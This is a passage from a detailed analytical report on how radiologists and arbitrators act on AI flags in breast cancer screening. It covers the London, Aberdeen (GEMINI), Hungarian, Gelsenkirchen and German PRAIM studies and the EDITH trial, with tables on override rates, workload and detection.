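AI probably had little to do with why the pairs dismissed the 13 screen-detected cancers. In the human arm, the pairs dismissed 26 cancers that the clinics had originally recalled, and in the AI arm they dismissed 24, including those 13. Arbitrators do not always reach the same decision on the same images, and the AI did not increase these losses.

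### Was the AI right for the right reason?

Specialists who had not taken part in the arbitration were able to mark where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. Warren and colleagues compared those positions with the AI's boxes.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other spot | 20 |
| One cancer but not another, in women with more than one | 4 |
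| Only places where there was no cancer | 36 |
| Cancer's location unknown | 9 |

For 36 women, the pairs were right about the spots that the AI had marked. Recalling these women might still have helped, because further imaging sometimes finds something unexpected, but the AI had given the pairs no good reason to recall them. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a Google article about the research, Xi and Golden (2026) describe all 93 cases as correct recall decisions that the pairs mistakenly overruled. A fairer count of the cancers that the AI marked and the pairs turned down is 48, or up to 57 if the AI also marked the right place in the nine women without a recorded location.

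That is still a large loss, because the pairs probably dismissed more than half of the early cancers that the AI had marked in the right place. At these two centers, the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, but it marked the cancer itself in only 16% and 15%, or roughly 57 women. The pairs overruled the AI on 48 cancers that it had marked correctly. At least 35 of those must have been interval or next-round cancers, because only 13 of all 93 overruled cancers were screen-detected.

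A mark in the right place does not prove that a reader could have seen the cancer. The specialists who drew the reference positions knew that a cancer had followed, and for interval and next-round cancers they sometimes had to mark where it would have been on the older image. Recalling a woman early also does not guarantee a diagnosis, as some of the Swiss cases showed, so the 31 interval and next-round cancers that the AI arm recalled are an upper limit on how many it would have diagnosed early.

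### Why the pairs dismissed correct marks

False marks may have made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A pair who see that the AI has marked two harmless spots have some reason to doubt its third mark. But part of this difference arises because the 36 women whose cancers the AI did not mark had only false marks. The pairs also overruled the AI for 24 women in whom it had marked only the cancer.

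Earlier mammograms are probably a better explanation. The AI analyzes only the current images, while the pairs could compare them with the previous round. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, though a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged too. Of the 93 women, 75.3% had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration. The readers said these images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the overruled cases that had them (the paper gives 65.7% in one place and 71% in another). They said the same of 60.0% of all the AI-arm cases with earlier images, so the comparison often changed decisions for women without cancer too. Without the earlier images, the readers might have recalled some of the 93 women, but they would probably also have recalled many more healthy women.

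The readers did not trust the AI much. In a survey at the end, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" it, five chose a higher rating, and one did not trust it at all. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, small specks of calcium that are often harmless but can be an early sign of cancer, and twelve said it was unreliable when there were earlier images. Readers were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cases, compared with 48% of all the AI-arm cases they arbitrated, but people who have just overruled an AI will naturally say they disagreed with it.

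It is less clear that the pairs judged the AI's flags more strictly than a colleague's. In the AI arm, the first reader alone flagged about 19 interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs dismissed about 13 of them. That is roughly two-thirds, compared with three-quarters for the AI's flags, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the rates differ. In the human arm, the pairs dismissed 30 of the 51 early cancers that a reader had flagged (59%). Distrust or the AI's misplaced marks could explain the higher losses in the AI arm. The faintness of early cancers seems to explain more of the result than distrust does, because the pairs dismissed most of them whether a reader or the AI had flagged them.

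### The effect on workload

Using the AI as the second reader halved the number of first and second readings by humans. The reduction falls to 46% after adding back the women whose scans the AI could not process, who would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the center that arbitrates every recall and by 142% at the center that arbitrates only disagreements. One reason for the difference is that human second readers at both centers could see the first reader's opinion, which makes agreement more likely, while the AI gave its opinion independently. Every new disagreement added a case to arbitrate at the center that arbitrates only disagreements.

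Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% at the center that arbitrates only disagreements and by 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Their own counts seem to give smaller savings. If each arbitration counts as five single readings, reading time falls by about a third at each center, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for all five services. The five-to-one ratio comes from an older British study of computer-aided detection, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single reading 25.

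Cutting reading time by a third is still valuable in a country that has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. But some centers have radiographers do much of the first and second reading and leave arbitration to others, so the AI could reduce one group's work while adding to the other's.

### What might save more of the early cancers

Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI use earlier mammograms, make fewer false marks, show whether it has found a lump or calcifications, and give a confidence score for each mark. Using earlier mammograms looks the most promising, because it would remove the readers' best reason for dismissing a correct mark and should also cut false alarms. Confidence scores may help less than expected, since clinicians at the Stockholm meeting had a score for every marked area and still dismissed 95% of AI-only flags.

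They also suggest training readers better and telling them which of the AI's flags turned out to be cancer. This feedback would be slow because screens are three years apart, but readers could get it immediately from old cases with known outcomes. The 100 training cases provided such feedback on a small scale.

Under other proposals, a program could respond to an AI flag by recalling women with very high scores without arbitration, or by offering some women an earlier screen or another kind of imaging. Automatic recall would catch obvious cancers, but the pairs already kept about 96% of the screen-detected cancers for recall. It would catch early cancers only if they also scored very high, and nearly three-quarters of interval and next-round cancers had no AI mark. An earlier screen fits the problem better, because a pair could decide that a spot does not justify recall today without making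 the woman wait three years for her next screen.

### The EDITH trial

A UK trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will test how arbitrators treat AI flags when their decisions affect patients. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centers. The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each center and randomly assign each clinic day to one of three arrangements:

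- **Standard reading.** Two people read each mammogram without AI.
- **AI as the second reader.** One person reads the mammogram, and the AI then checks it for cancers that the person may have missed.
- **AI triage.** The AI reads first. One person reads the scans it rates as low-risk and two people read those it rates as high-risk, all of them knowing its result. Scans with a very high score always go to arbitration, even if both readers consider them normal.

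Arbitrators can dismiss any AI flag in either AI arrangement. The rule for very high scores guarantees only that they look at the case.

The EDITH researchers will consider an AI arrangement a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard reading, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. In the London study, the AI arm found 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 women before arbitration and 0.2 more afterwards. If EDITH's arbitrators behave like the London pairs, replacing the second reader with AI could fall well short of the detection target even if the AI performs well. This is only a rough guide, because EDITH's products and thresholds will differ from those of the Google system used in London.

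EDITH's readers will have more practice than the London pairs had. According to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each center starts with a short period in which two people read as usual and may also consider the AI's result, partly to get used to it. The researchers will record arbitration rates and how readers' behavior varies with the AI product and its threshold.

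The trial started late. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported the government's February 2025 announcement of a plan to test five AI products from that April. The registry entry later gave May 2026 as the starting date. Zhang (2026) reported in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that recruitment began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. The government had presented the technology as a way for one specialist to do the work of two, but the Royal College of Radiologists warned in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

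The main analysis will cover recalls and cancers found at screening, and will come before the researchers know about most interval cancers. They plan to count those after every woman has had a second screen or more than three years of follow-up. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the program's length at three years. If recruitment takes that long, the full count of cancers that readers and arbitrators missed cannot be ready before late 2032.

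## Aberdeen and Hungary: AI as an extra check after double reading

In the London study, the AI replaced the second reader. A program can instead keep both readers and use the AI only after they have finished. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output and settle any disagreement in the usual way. If they decide to recall a woman, the recall goes ahead whatever the AI's result. If they decide not to, but the AI flagged her scan, one or more experienced readers review it with the AI's marks on the images and make the final decision.

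In this arrangement the AI can add recalls but cannot remove any, so its contribution is easy to count. By the time the extra reviewers see the scans, the first readers have already picked out the obvious cancers. Most of the remaining AI flags are therefore false alarms, and even excellent reviewers would dismiss most of them.

### GEMINI in Aberdeen

The GEMINI study tested Mia, an AI made by the British company Kheiron, in Aberdeen's routine screening service between February and October 2023. De Vries, Lip and colleagues' *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports the results. Kheiron staff co-wrote the paper, but university and health service researchers analysed the data in a workspace that the company could not access.

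Among the 10,889 women in the study, ordinary double reading led to about 485 recalls and found 106 cancers. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, including 1,345 whom the readers had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers from a group of five then reviewed each of these cases. They recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer.

The reviewers therefore dismissed 95.9% of the flags that reached them. The override rate falls to about 81% if it also counts the roughly 245 flagged women whom the first readers had already recalled. Recalling all 1,345 women whose flags reached the reviewers would have raised the recall rate from 4.5% to nearly 17%. With the review, recalls rose by 11% and cancer detections by 10%. The PPV of the extra recalls was 20%, close to the center's usual 22%.

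The organizers had expected the reviewers to dismiss almost exactly this share. Kheiron, Grampian Health Board and the University of Aberdeen's *GEMINI Evaluation Plan* (2023) predicted that about a tenth of women would need an extra review and that this review would lead to the recall of 0.37% of all women, which implies an override rate of about 96%. The reviewers had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones, using the criteria by which British auditors judge whether a reader can learn from an interval cancer, so on paper their standard was not especially strict.

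Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration. In each case, one of the first two readers had wanted to recall the woman, and a third reader had decided against it. The AI's flag reopened the case and sent it to a new panel, which could see the earlier decision and reversed it.

In the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, a woman whose cancer was found this way describes her tumor as "too small to be detected by the human eye". That can't be quite right, because experienced readers had to see something suspicious before they recalled her, though the tumor was easy to miss until they knew where to look. The university also describes most of the extra cancers as invasive and high-grade. Seven of the 11 were invasive, but only one of those was grade 3, the most aggressive grade. The other four were ductal carcinoma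 in situ, three of them high-grade.

### What happened to patients and what was simulated

GEMINI's best-known result is that AI could find 10.4% more cancers without more recalls and with up to 31% less reading. (The University of Aberdeen's March 2024 announcement, *More breast cancers detected in first evaluation of breast screening AI*, put the gain at 12%.) The extra cancers were actually detected, but the reduction in reading was simulated. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of using the AI. Only the extra review affected anyone's care, and by itself it increased both recalls and workload.

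Their main simulation combined the extra review with a rule that nobody else reads a scan if the first reader and the AI both consider it normal. Applied to the opinions already on record, this rule would have prevented about 59 recalls, slightly more than the 55 that the extra review added, without losing any of the 106 cancers.

However, the rule removes the main safeguard of the live design. A second reader who never sees a scan cannot ask for a recall, so the AI and the first reader can together block one. The simulation also assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no colleague would check most of their scans. The 31% saving assumes that one person does each extra review, but the study used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19% respectively.

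According to the evaluation plan, the extra review "can only result in more cancers being detected, not less". This holds as long as the first two readers stay as careful as before. Over several years, readers who know that an AI will check the scans they judge normal might become less careful. There was no sign of this in Aberdeen. De Vries and colleagues suspect that taking part in a study may have made the routine reading there better than usual.

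### The earlier rollout in Hungary

The screening provider MaMMa Klinika had already used Kheiron's AI as an extra check at four sites in Hungary. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how the provider introduced it in three phases.

| | First pilot | Extended pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April–September 2021 | April–December 2021 | July 2022–January 2023 |
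| Women | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| AI flags reviewed | 396 (10.6%) | 1,024 (11.2%) | 1,186 (7.4%) |
| Women recalled after review | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of reviewed flags dismissed | 98.5% | 97.9% | 96.0% |

The extended pilot includes the women from the first one, so the totals come from the last two columns. The extra AI check found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more recalls. Double reading had found 364 cancers in the same women, so the check increased detection by about 7%.

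In the first pilot, a single senior radiologist reviewed the flags, and every woman recalled had cancer (a PPV of 100%). This suggests that the reviewer recalled only the clearest cases. In the extended pilot, three radiologists looked at every flag before one of them made the decision, and 59% of the recalled women had cancer. In routine use, one of the three reviewed each case alone, and 23% of the recalled women had cancer.

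In routine use, the reviewers recalled women for twice as large a share of flags as in the extended pilot, but found slightly fewer cancers per flag. The numbers are small enough that this could be due to chance. Reviewers may have been more cautious in the pilots because the women had already received their double-reading result, so a recall meant contradicting an all-clear. In routine use, the clinics waited for the review before giving women their results.

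The provider raised the AI's threshold before routine use because it lacked the staff to review 11% of all scans. Ng and colleagues calculated that a still higher threshold would have cut the flags to check across the last two phases from 2,210 to 731, and the reviewers would still have found 21 of the 24 cancers. The other 1,479 flags led to 32 recalls and the detection of three cancers.

Aberdeen's results are similar. A higher threshold there would have cut the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and missed one of the 11 cancers. In both places, therefore, much of the reviewers' work was dismissing low-scoring flags that the software could have left out. But these calculations include only cancers that the reviewers decided to investigate. If they wrongly dismissed cancers among the low-scoring flags, a higher threshold would look harmless only because of those errors.

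Setting the threshold well also takes preparation. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before GEMINI began, but the organizers did not have time and used thresholds from older Aberdeen mammograms. Mia then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the older data, a smaller drift than the one in London.

The Hungarian paper has almost no information about mistaken dismissals, because its follow-up lasted only two to nine months. Its sensitivity figures imply that the researchers knew of ten further cancers in the last two phases that both double reading and the extra review had missed. Ng and colleagues do not say whether the AI had flagged these cancers. Longer follow-up from these sites does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

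### A third reader in Germany

A screening unit in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, tried a slightly different arrangement between August 2023 and February 2024. Its AI, Transpara, sent every scan with the top risk score of 10 to the normal consensus meeting, where two readers and a program director discussed it alongside the cases radiologists had flagged. The first readers did not see the AI's results, but those at the meeting did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome for 15,356 women.

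Adding the AI increased the number of cases at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115. Subtracting their totals from one another gives the results according to who had flagged the woman:

| Who flagged the woman | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 6.7% |
| One or both radiologists, not the AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3.1% |
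| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 | 33% |

The meeting dismissed 712 of the 861 AI-only flags, or 83%. As in Stockholm, it was much more likely to recall a woman when a radiologist had flagged her than when only the AI had. Yet roughly 12 cancers were found per 1,000 flags in both groups. Nobody knows how many cancers the meeting dismissed in either group, because Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women long enough to count interval or next-round cancers.

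Each extra cancer came with about 14 false alarms, compared with four in Aberdeen. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing type. Finding such a cancer early may spare a woman more difficult treatment later, but some slow-growing cancers would never have caused any trouble. Lehnen and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type with fewer treatment options. In one of the 13 cases, the AI gave the woman a top score because of a spot in the wrong breast. The samples are too small to show that Transpara is generally worse at finding aggressive cancers, but these women benefited because the AI could not cancel a recall.

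### How the Aberdeen reviewers dismissed flags

Unusually, GEMINI recorded why the reviewers dismissed each flag and how long they took. Of the 1,290 dismissals, 53.6% were made because the mammogram showed no notable change from the woman's earlier ones. In another 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Scars and other effects of surgery accounted for 2.6%, and areas that doctors had already investigated without finding cancer accounted for 1.6%.

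The reviewers saw no lesion in only 2.4% of dismissals. In most of the others, they could see what the AI had marked but interpreted it differently. More than half the time, they also relied on earlier mammograms, which Mia, like the London AI, does not use.

Some flags for calcifications look avoidable. In the German study, none of the top-scoring scans that Transpara flagged only for calcifications turned out to be cancer if the marked area scored below 75 out of 100. Lehnen and colleagues noticed this afterwards, so it needs testing on new scans before a program relies on it.

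A member of the GEMINI team timed the reviews with a stopwatch:

| Length of review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

Most of the reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. At this center, a normal first or second reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and an arbitration takes one to two minutes. If each review lasted the midpoint of its time band, the reviews took about 12 hours in total. With two or three readers present, that is two to three hours of senior staff time for each additional cancer, which seems modest.

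De Vries and colleagues conclude that the reviewers were "willing and able to critically assess and quickly override the AI opinion". There is some support for this. The reviewers had at most three marked areas to check, and an experienced reader can quickly see that a spot looks the same as it did three years ago. Three of the 11 cancers also came from reviews of 30 seconds or less, so the reviewers did not dismiss everything they looked at briefly.

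The rise in recalls with longer reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. Deciding to recall a woman probably takes more discussion than deciding not to, so the same pattern would appear if the reviewers were dismissing most flags out of habit. Habit is a risk in this job because only about one flag in 120 led to a cancer diagnosis, and someone who dismissed every flag without looking would have agreed with the panel 96% of the time. The reviewers also knew they were being timed, and they did this for only seven months. Reviewers might be less attentive after five years of dismissing flags.

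The most common reason for dismissing an AI flag, that the images show no change since last time, also deserves the closest check. In Warren and colleagues' study, most of the women with cancer for whom the reader pairs overruled the AI also had earlier images. "No change" is a good reason to dismiss most flags, but it may fail for slow-growing cancers, which are the most likely to look unchanged. These made up nearly all the cancers that only the AI flagged in Germany, and they are the kind that an extra AI check is most likely to add.

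Distrust of the software may matter less. In an experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that an AI had flagged. They knew the flag came from an AI in seven of those cases and did not know in the other six.

### What follow-up would settle

Women in Aberdeen have a mammogram every three years, so those in GEMINI were due back between February and October 2026. De Vries and colleagues plan to count the interval cancers through the center's normal audits, but no results seem to be available yet.

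The most informative group will be the 841 women whom the reviewers dismissed within 30 seconds. This group would have about 28 later cancers if the quick dismissals were no better than London's (3.3%), and about seven if the reviewers had picked out women at only average risk (0.8%). The number could fall below 28 even if the reviewers had no special skill, because Mia flagged almost twice the share of women that the London AI did and so probably included more at low risk. But a result close to 28 or to seven would be strong evidence on whether 30 seconds was enough.

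The researchers would then need to check whether each cancer appeared where the AI had put its mark, and whether a reader could have recognized it. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location*, a Norwegian review, examined 120 interval cancers in women whose earlier scans had received the AI's top score. The AI had marked the right place in 93 of them. Looking back, radiologists judged that 13 of those 93 cancers had been missed and that 43 had shown minimal signs. The other 37 looked normal at the marked spot even to radiologists who knew that a cancer had followed. If Aberdeen's cases are similar, readers there may have had good reason to dismiss the AI's marks for a large minority of the cancers it located correctly.

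Follow-up could also help to show whether the extra review prevents interval cancers. During the study, a software fault kept the scans of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, so these women had only ordinary double reading. They make a reasonable comparison group because their median age, recall rate and cancer detection rate were almost the same as those of the women whose scans did reach the AI. But at the London rate of about three interval cancers per 1,000 women, the group would have only about 15 such cancers, so it could reveal only a large difference.

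## Germany: a warning shown after the radiologist has called a scan normal

If a radiologist calls a scan normal but the AI's score is very high, software from the Berlin company Vara shows a warning, and that radiologist must either change the assessment or confirm it. In Aberdeen and Gelsenkirchen, groups of clinicians instead reviewed the AI's flags after both readers had finished.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed the use of this software at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Their study, PRAIM, covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 and the 119 radiologists who read their mammograms. Two radiologists read each scan, and any scan that either found suspicious went to a consensus meeting.

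Each radiologist chose, scan by scan, whether to use Vara's viewer or the usual software, so the study had no random assignment. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. Both readers used it for 107,769 of these women. The other 201,079 women in the study form the control group.

Vara paid for the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Eisemann and colleagues disclosed that three of them were Vara employees with stock options, and that five others were Vara customers who took part as radiologists. Researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis.

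### An AI that gives a result only when it is confident

Vara's AI scores each scan from 0 to 1, and the software applies two thresholds. It tags the roughly 60% of scans with the lowest scores as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, before anyone opens the images. The 1.5% with the highest scores can trigger what Vara calls the safety net, a warning that marks the suspicious area. The remaining scans get neither a tag nor a warning. Unlike the AIs in London and Aberdeen, Vara's also uses the woman's earlier mammograms when they are available.

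The company calls this approach decision referral. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested it on 82,851 past examinations from two German sites that had no part in developing the AI (*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, 2022).

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
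| AI for the clearest scans, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but more accurate on the scans with the highest and lowest scores. The two together therefore did better than either alone.

This was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every normal tag and every warning. It included only cancers that double reading had found, so its "missed" cancers were ones that one reader had overlooked and the other had caught. It therefore could not show how many more cancers the AI would find in a program that already has two readers. Vara (2026) describes another simulation that also included interval cancers. In that simulation, decision referral raised the share of cancers the program caught by 3.9 percentage points, from 59.7%.

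The warning appears after the radiologist's first assessment, to limit automation bias. *The Case of Missed Cancers* (Chorev, 2020) describes an earlier AI prototype that worked in a similar way. It would have raised 8.5 alerts per 1,000 cases and caught 11.7% of the cancers that radiologists had missed. In a small test with 120 examinations, it helped three of five radiologists find missed cancers.

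With Vara's software, however, the first assessment is not fully independent, because radiologists can see the normal tags in their worklist. Of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, only 20 were on tagged scans. A radiologist who opens an untagged scan therefore knows that it is among the minority of scans that contain nearly all the cancers.

### From 3,959 high scores to 204 cancers

Eisemann and colleagues counted what happened at each step in the AI group.

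| Step | Women | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's score was high enough for a warning | 3,959 | – |
| A radiologist called the scan normal and saw the warning | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| The program recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

In the 1,726 cases where no warning appeared, the radiologist using Vara's viewer had already marked the scan as suspicious. When a warning did appear, clinicians could dismiss it at two points. Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings and accepted 1,077, and the consensus meeting then decided against recall in 536 of the accepted cases.

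Together, these decisions overrode 1,692 of the 2,233 warnings (76%). The true override rate may be slightly lower, because the other reader could have sent some of the women to the meeting anyway, and the paper does not count recalls after a rejected warning.

Clinicians dismissed 95% of AI-only flags in Stockholm and 83% in Gelsenkirchen. Vara's stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference. Its AI scored 15 women per 1,000 high enough for a warning, while the AI in Stockholm flagged 57 and the one in Aberdeen 146. Accepting a warning is also a small step, because it only sends the case to the consensus meeting. The German radiologist does not know what the other reader concluded, whereas clinicians at the Stockholm meeting knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious.

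Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans in the safety-net category, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. Most of the reviews in Aberdeen took 30 seconds or less. But the 99-second figure includes the first look at the images, so it does not measure how long radiologists spent considering the warning.

### How many of the 204 cancers were extra

Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers "would have been missed otherwise", which is true of some of them. In one case they illustrate, both readers initially called the scan normal but changed their minds after the warning marked a distortion in the right breast. The woman had an invasive cancer that had not spread to her lymph nodes.

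In other cases, though, only one reader may have missed the cancer. The other reader's suspicion would then have sent the woman to the consensus meeting without the AI. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues found that such disagreements are common in double reading.

In the earlier simulation, at thresholds close to PRAIM's, warnings recovered about 2.4% to 3.8% of the cancers in the dataset for each reader, all of which a colleague had found anyway. At that rate, roughly 50 to 80 of the 204 cancers in PRAIM would have reached the meeting without a warning. The other 125 to 155, or about 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 women, would have been found only because of the warning. This estimate assumes that radiologists accept every warning about a cancer that a colleague also found. If they reject some, fewer of the 204 would have reached the meeting anyway, and the gain from the warnings is larger.

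### Recalls that went against a normal tag

Clinicians also overruled some of the AI's normal tags. In the AI group, 8,032 scans with a normal tag went to a consensus meeting, which recalled 1,905 of the women. Only 82 of them needed a biopsy, and 20 had cancer.

The program therefore found one cancer for every 95 recalls of scans the AI had tagged normal, compared with one for every 2.7 recalls after a radiologist accepted a warning. Recalls of scans tagged normal accounted for 16% of all recalls in the AI group and 1.2% of its cancers. In Stockholm, the meeting recalled about 35 women for each cancer it found among those the AI had rated normal. The German figure is higher partly because Vara's AI tags only the lowest-scoring scans as normal, while the Stockholm AI counted every scan below its single threshold as normal.

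Only some of these recalls were deliberate overrides. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one reader used Vara's viewer, and the other may have referred a woman without knowing that her scan had been tagged normal. In another case that Eisemann and colleagues illustrate, both readers used the viewer and disagreed with the normal tag. The woman had a 9 mm invasive cancer and would not have been recalled if the program had followed the tag.

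The tag might also have led radiologists to overlook cancers. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 0.13 per 1,000. The AI scored the control group's scans in the same way, and radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 that qualified for the tag, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, they would have found about 36 cancers among the AI group's tagged scans.

Automation bias is one possible reason. Radiologists read tagged scans in a median of 16 seconds, and the viewer let them go through a list of only tagged scans one after another. But radiologists who noticed something odd on a tagged scan may have switched to their usual software, which would have moved some of the cancers into the control group. With so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance.

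Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias could be useful, because a "normal" tag may discourage needless recalls. The raw counts do not support this. Radiologists recalled 12.3 of every 1,000 women with tagged scans in the AI group, and 10.8 of every 1,000 women in the control group whose scans qualified for the tag. But the mix of radiologists differed between the groups, so this comparison does not rule out the effect.

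### More cancers, mostly at an early stage

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues reported these results:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |
| All cancers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) |
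| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) |

Screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, with no rise in recalls. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is non-invasive. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers found after a radiologist accepted a warning, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 17% of cancers in the control group.

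This raises the risk of overdiagnosis, or finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, who may then have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy. But some of these early cancers would have become invasive, and finding them sooner could spare women harsher treatment. To tell whether earlier detection helps, researchers need to check whether women in the AI group have fewer invasive cancers over the following years.

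Overdiagnosis also makes it harder to tell when an override is a mistake. If a radiologist rejects a correct warning about a cancer that would have stayed harmless, the woman is better off. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that rejected warnings could be either missed opportunities or a useful protection against overdiagnosis and needless recalls.

Unexpectedly, radiologists found 29% fewer grade 3 invasive cancers in the AI group, and the confidence interval only just excludes no difference. The AI cannot have reduced how many women arrived with these cancers, so either radiologists using it missed more of them, the difference is due to chance, or the two groups of women were not quite comparable.

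### Radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI

During the study, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists were looking at the normal tags before choosing which software to use. They read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

Radiologists had practical reasons for using a viewer other than Vara's. Enlarging all four images at once helps with a suspicious scan, but Vara's viewer could not do this for much of the study. Marks radiologists made in one viewer also did not display properly in another, so using the same software as colleagues made the consensus meeting easier.

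This habit moved suspicious scans, and therefore cancers, into the control group. Even a small imbalance can distort the results. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists used the AI for 66.8% of one type of scan and 61.7% of the other, the two groups' detection rates would differ by 13.6% even if the AI had no effect. In PRAIM, radiologists used the AI for 59% of the scans that qualified for a normal tag and 53% of the others.

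The researchers therefore dropped their original analysis plan and simulated several alternatives to find one that removed the bias. The method they chose estimates each scan's chance of ending up in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether it qualified for a normal tag. It gives the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, and little to scans that were almost certain to end up in one of them.

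The correction changed the results a great deal. The middle row below shows a simpler adjustment, calculated from the published counts. It only gives both groups the same mix of tagged and untagged scans.

| AI group compared with control group | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +8% | +16% |
| Adjusted for the normal tag only | +23% | +28% |
| Adjusted for the tag and the radiologists | +17.6% | −2.5% |

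The radiologists who used the AI most seem to recall more women anyway. Comparing each set of radiologists with itself is a sensible way to allow for this. But the finding that recalls did not rise depends entirely on this adjustment, which changes the result by far more than any remaining effect of the AI.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, rates the evidence from PRAIM and four other non-randomized studies as "very low" certainty. Its main objection to PRAIM is that radiologists who opted in may differ from those who did not. This is less of a problem than the choice of scans, because at least 108 of the 119 radiologists contributed to both groups and the analysis compared like with like.

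The correction treats all untagged scans alike, although some look slightly unusual and others almost certainly show cancer. Among untagged scans, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough for a warning, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have started with more of the scans most likely to show cancer, which would exaggerate its detection rate. Differences between sites could also explain this gap, in which case the adjustment for radiologists would correct for much of it. The shortage of grade 3 cancers in the AI group is weak evidence of a bias in the opposite direction.

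Eisemann and colleagues defend their correction with several checks. When they also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, the increase in detection stayed at 17.6%. They then ran the analysis with a made-up intervention that could not have had any effect and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the correct answer of zero. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so this check could have missed a fairly large bias. They have published their anonymized data, so others can try different corrections.

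The 204 cancers provide a check that does not depend on the control group. Even if all of them were extra, the warnings added only 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, less than the reported gain of 1.0. Removing the 50 to 80 likely duplicates lowers the gain to 0.5–0.6 per 1,000, or roughly 10%, which is within the study's confidence interval and seems more realistic than 17.6%. Radiologists may also have found more cancers by spending their time on the untagged scans, but the study did not measure reading times in the control group.

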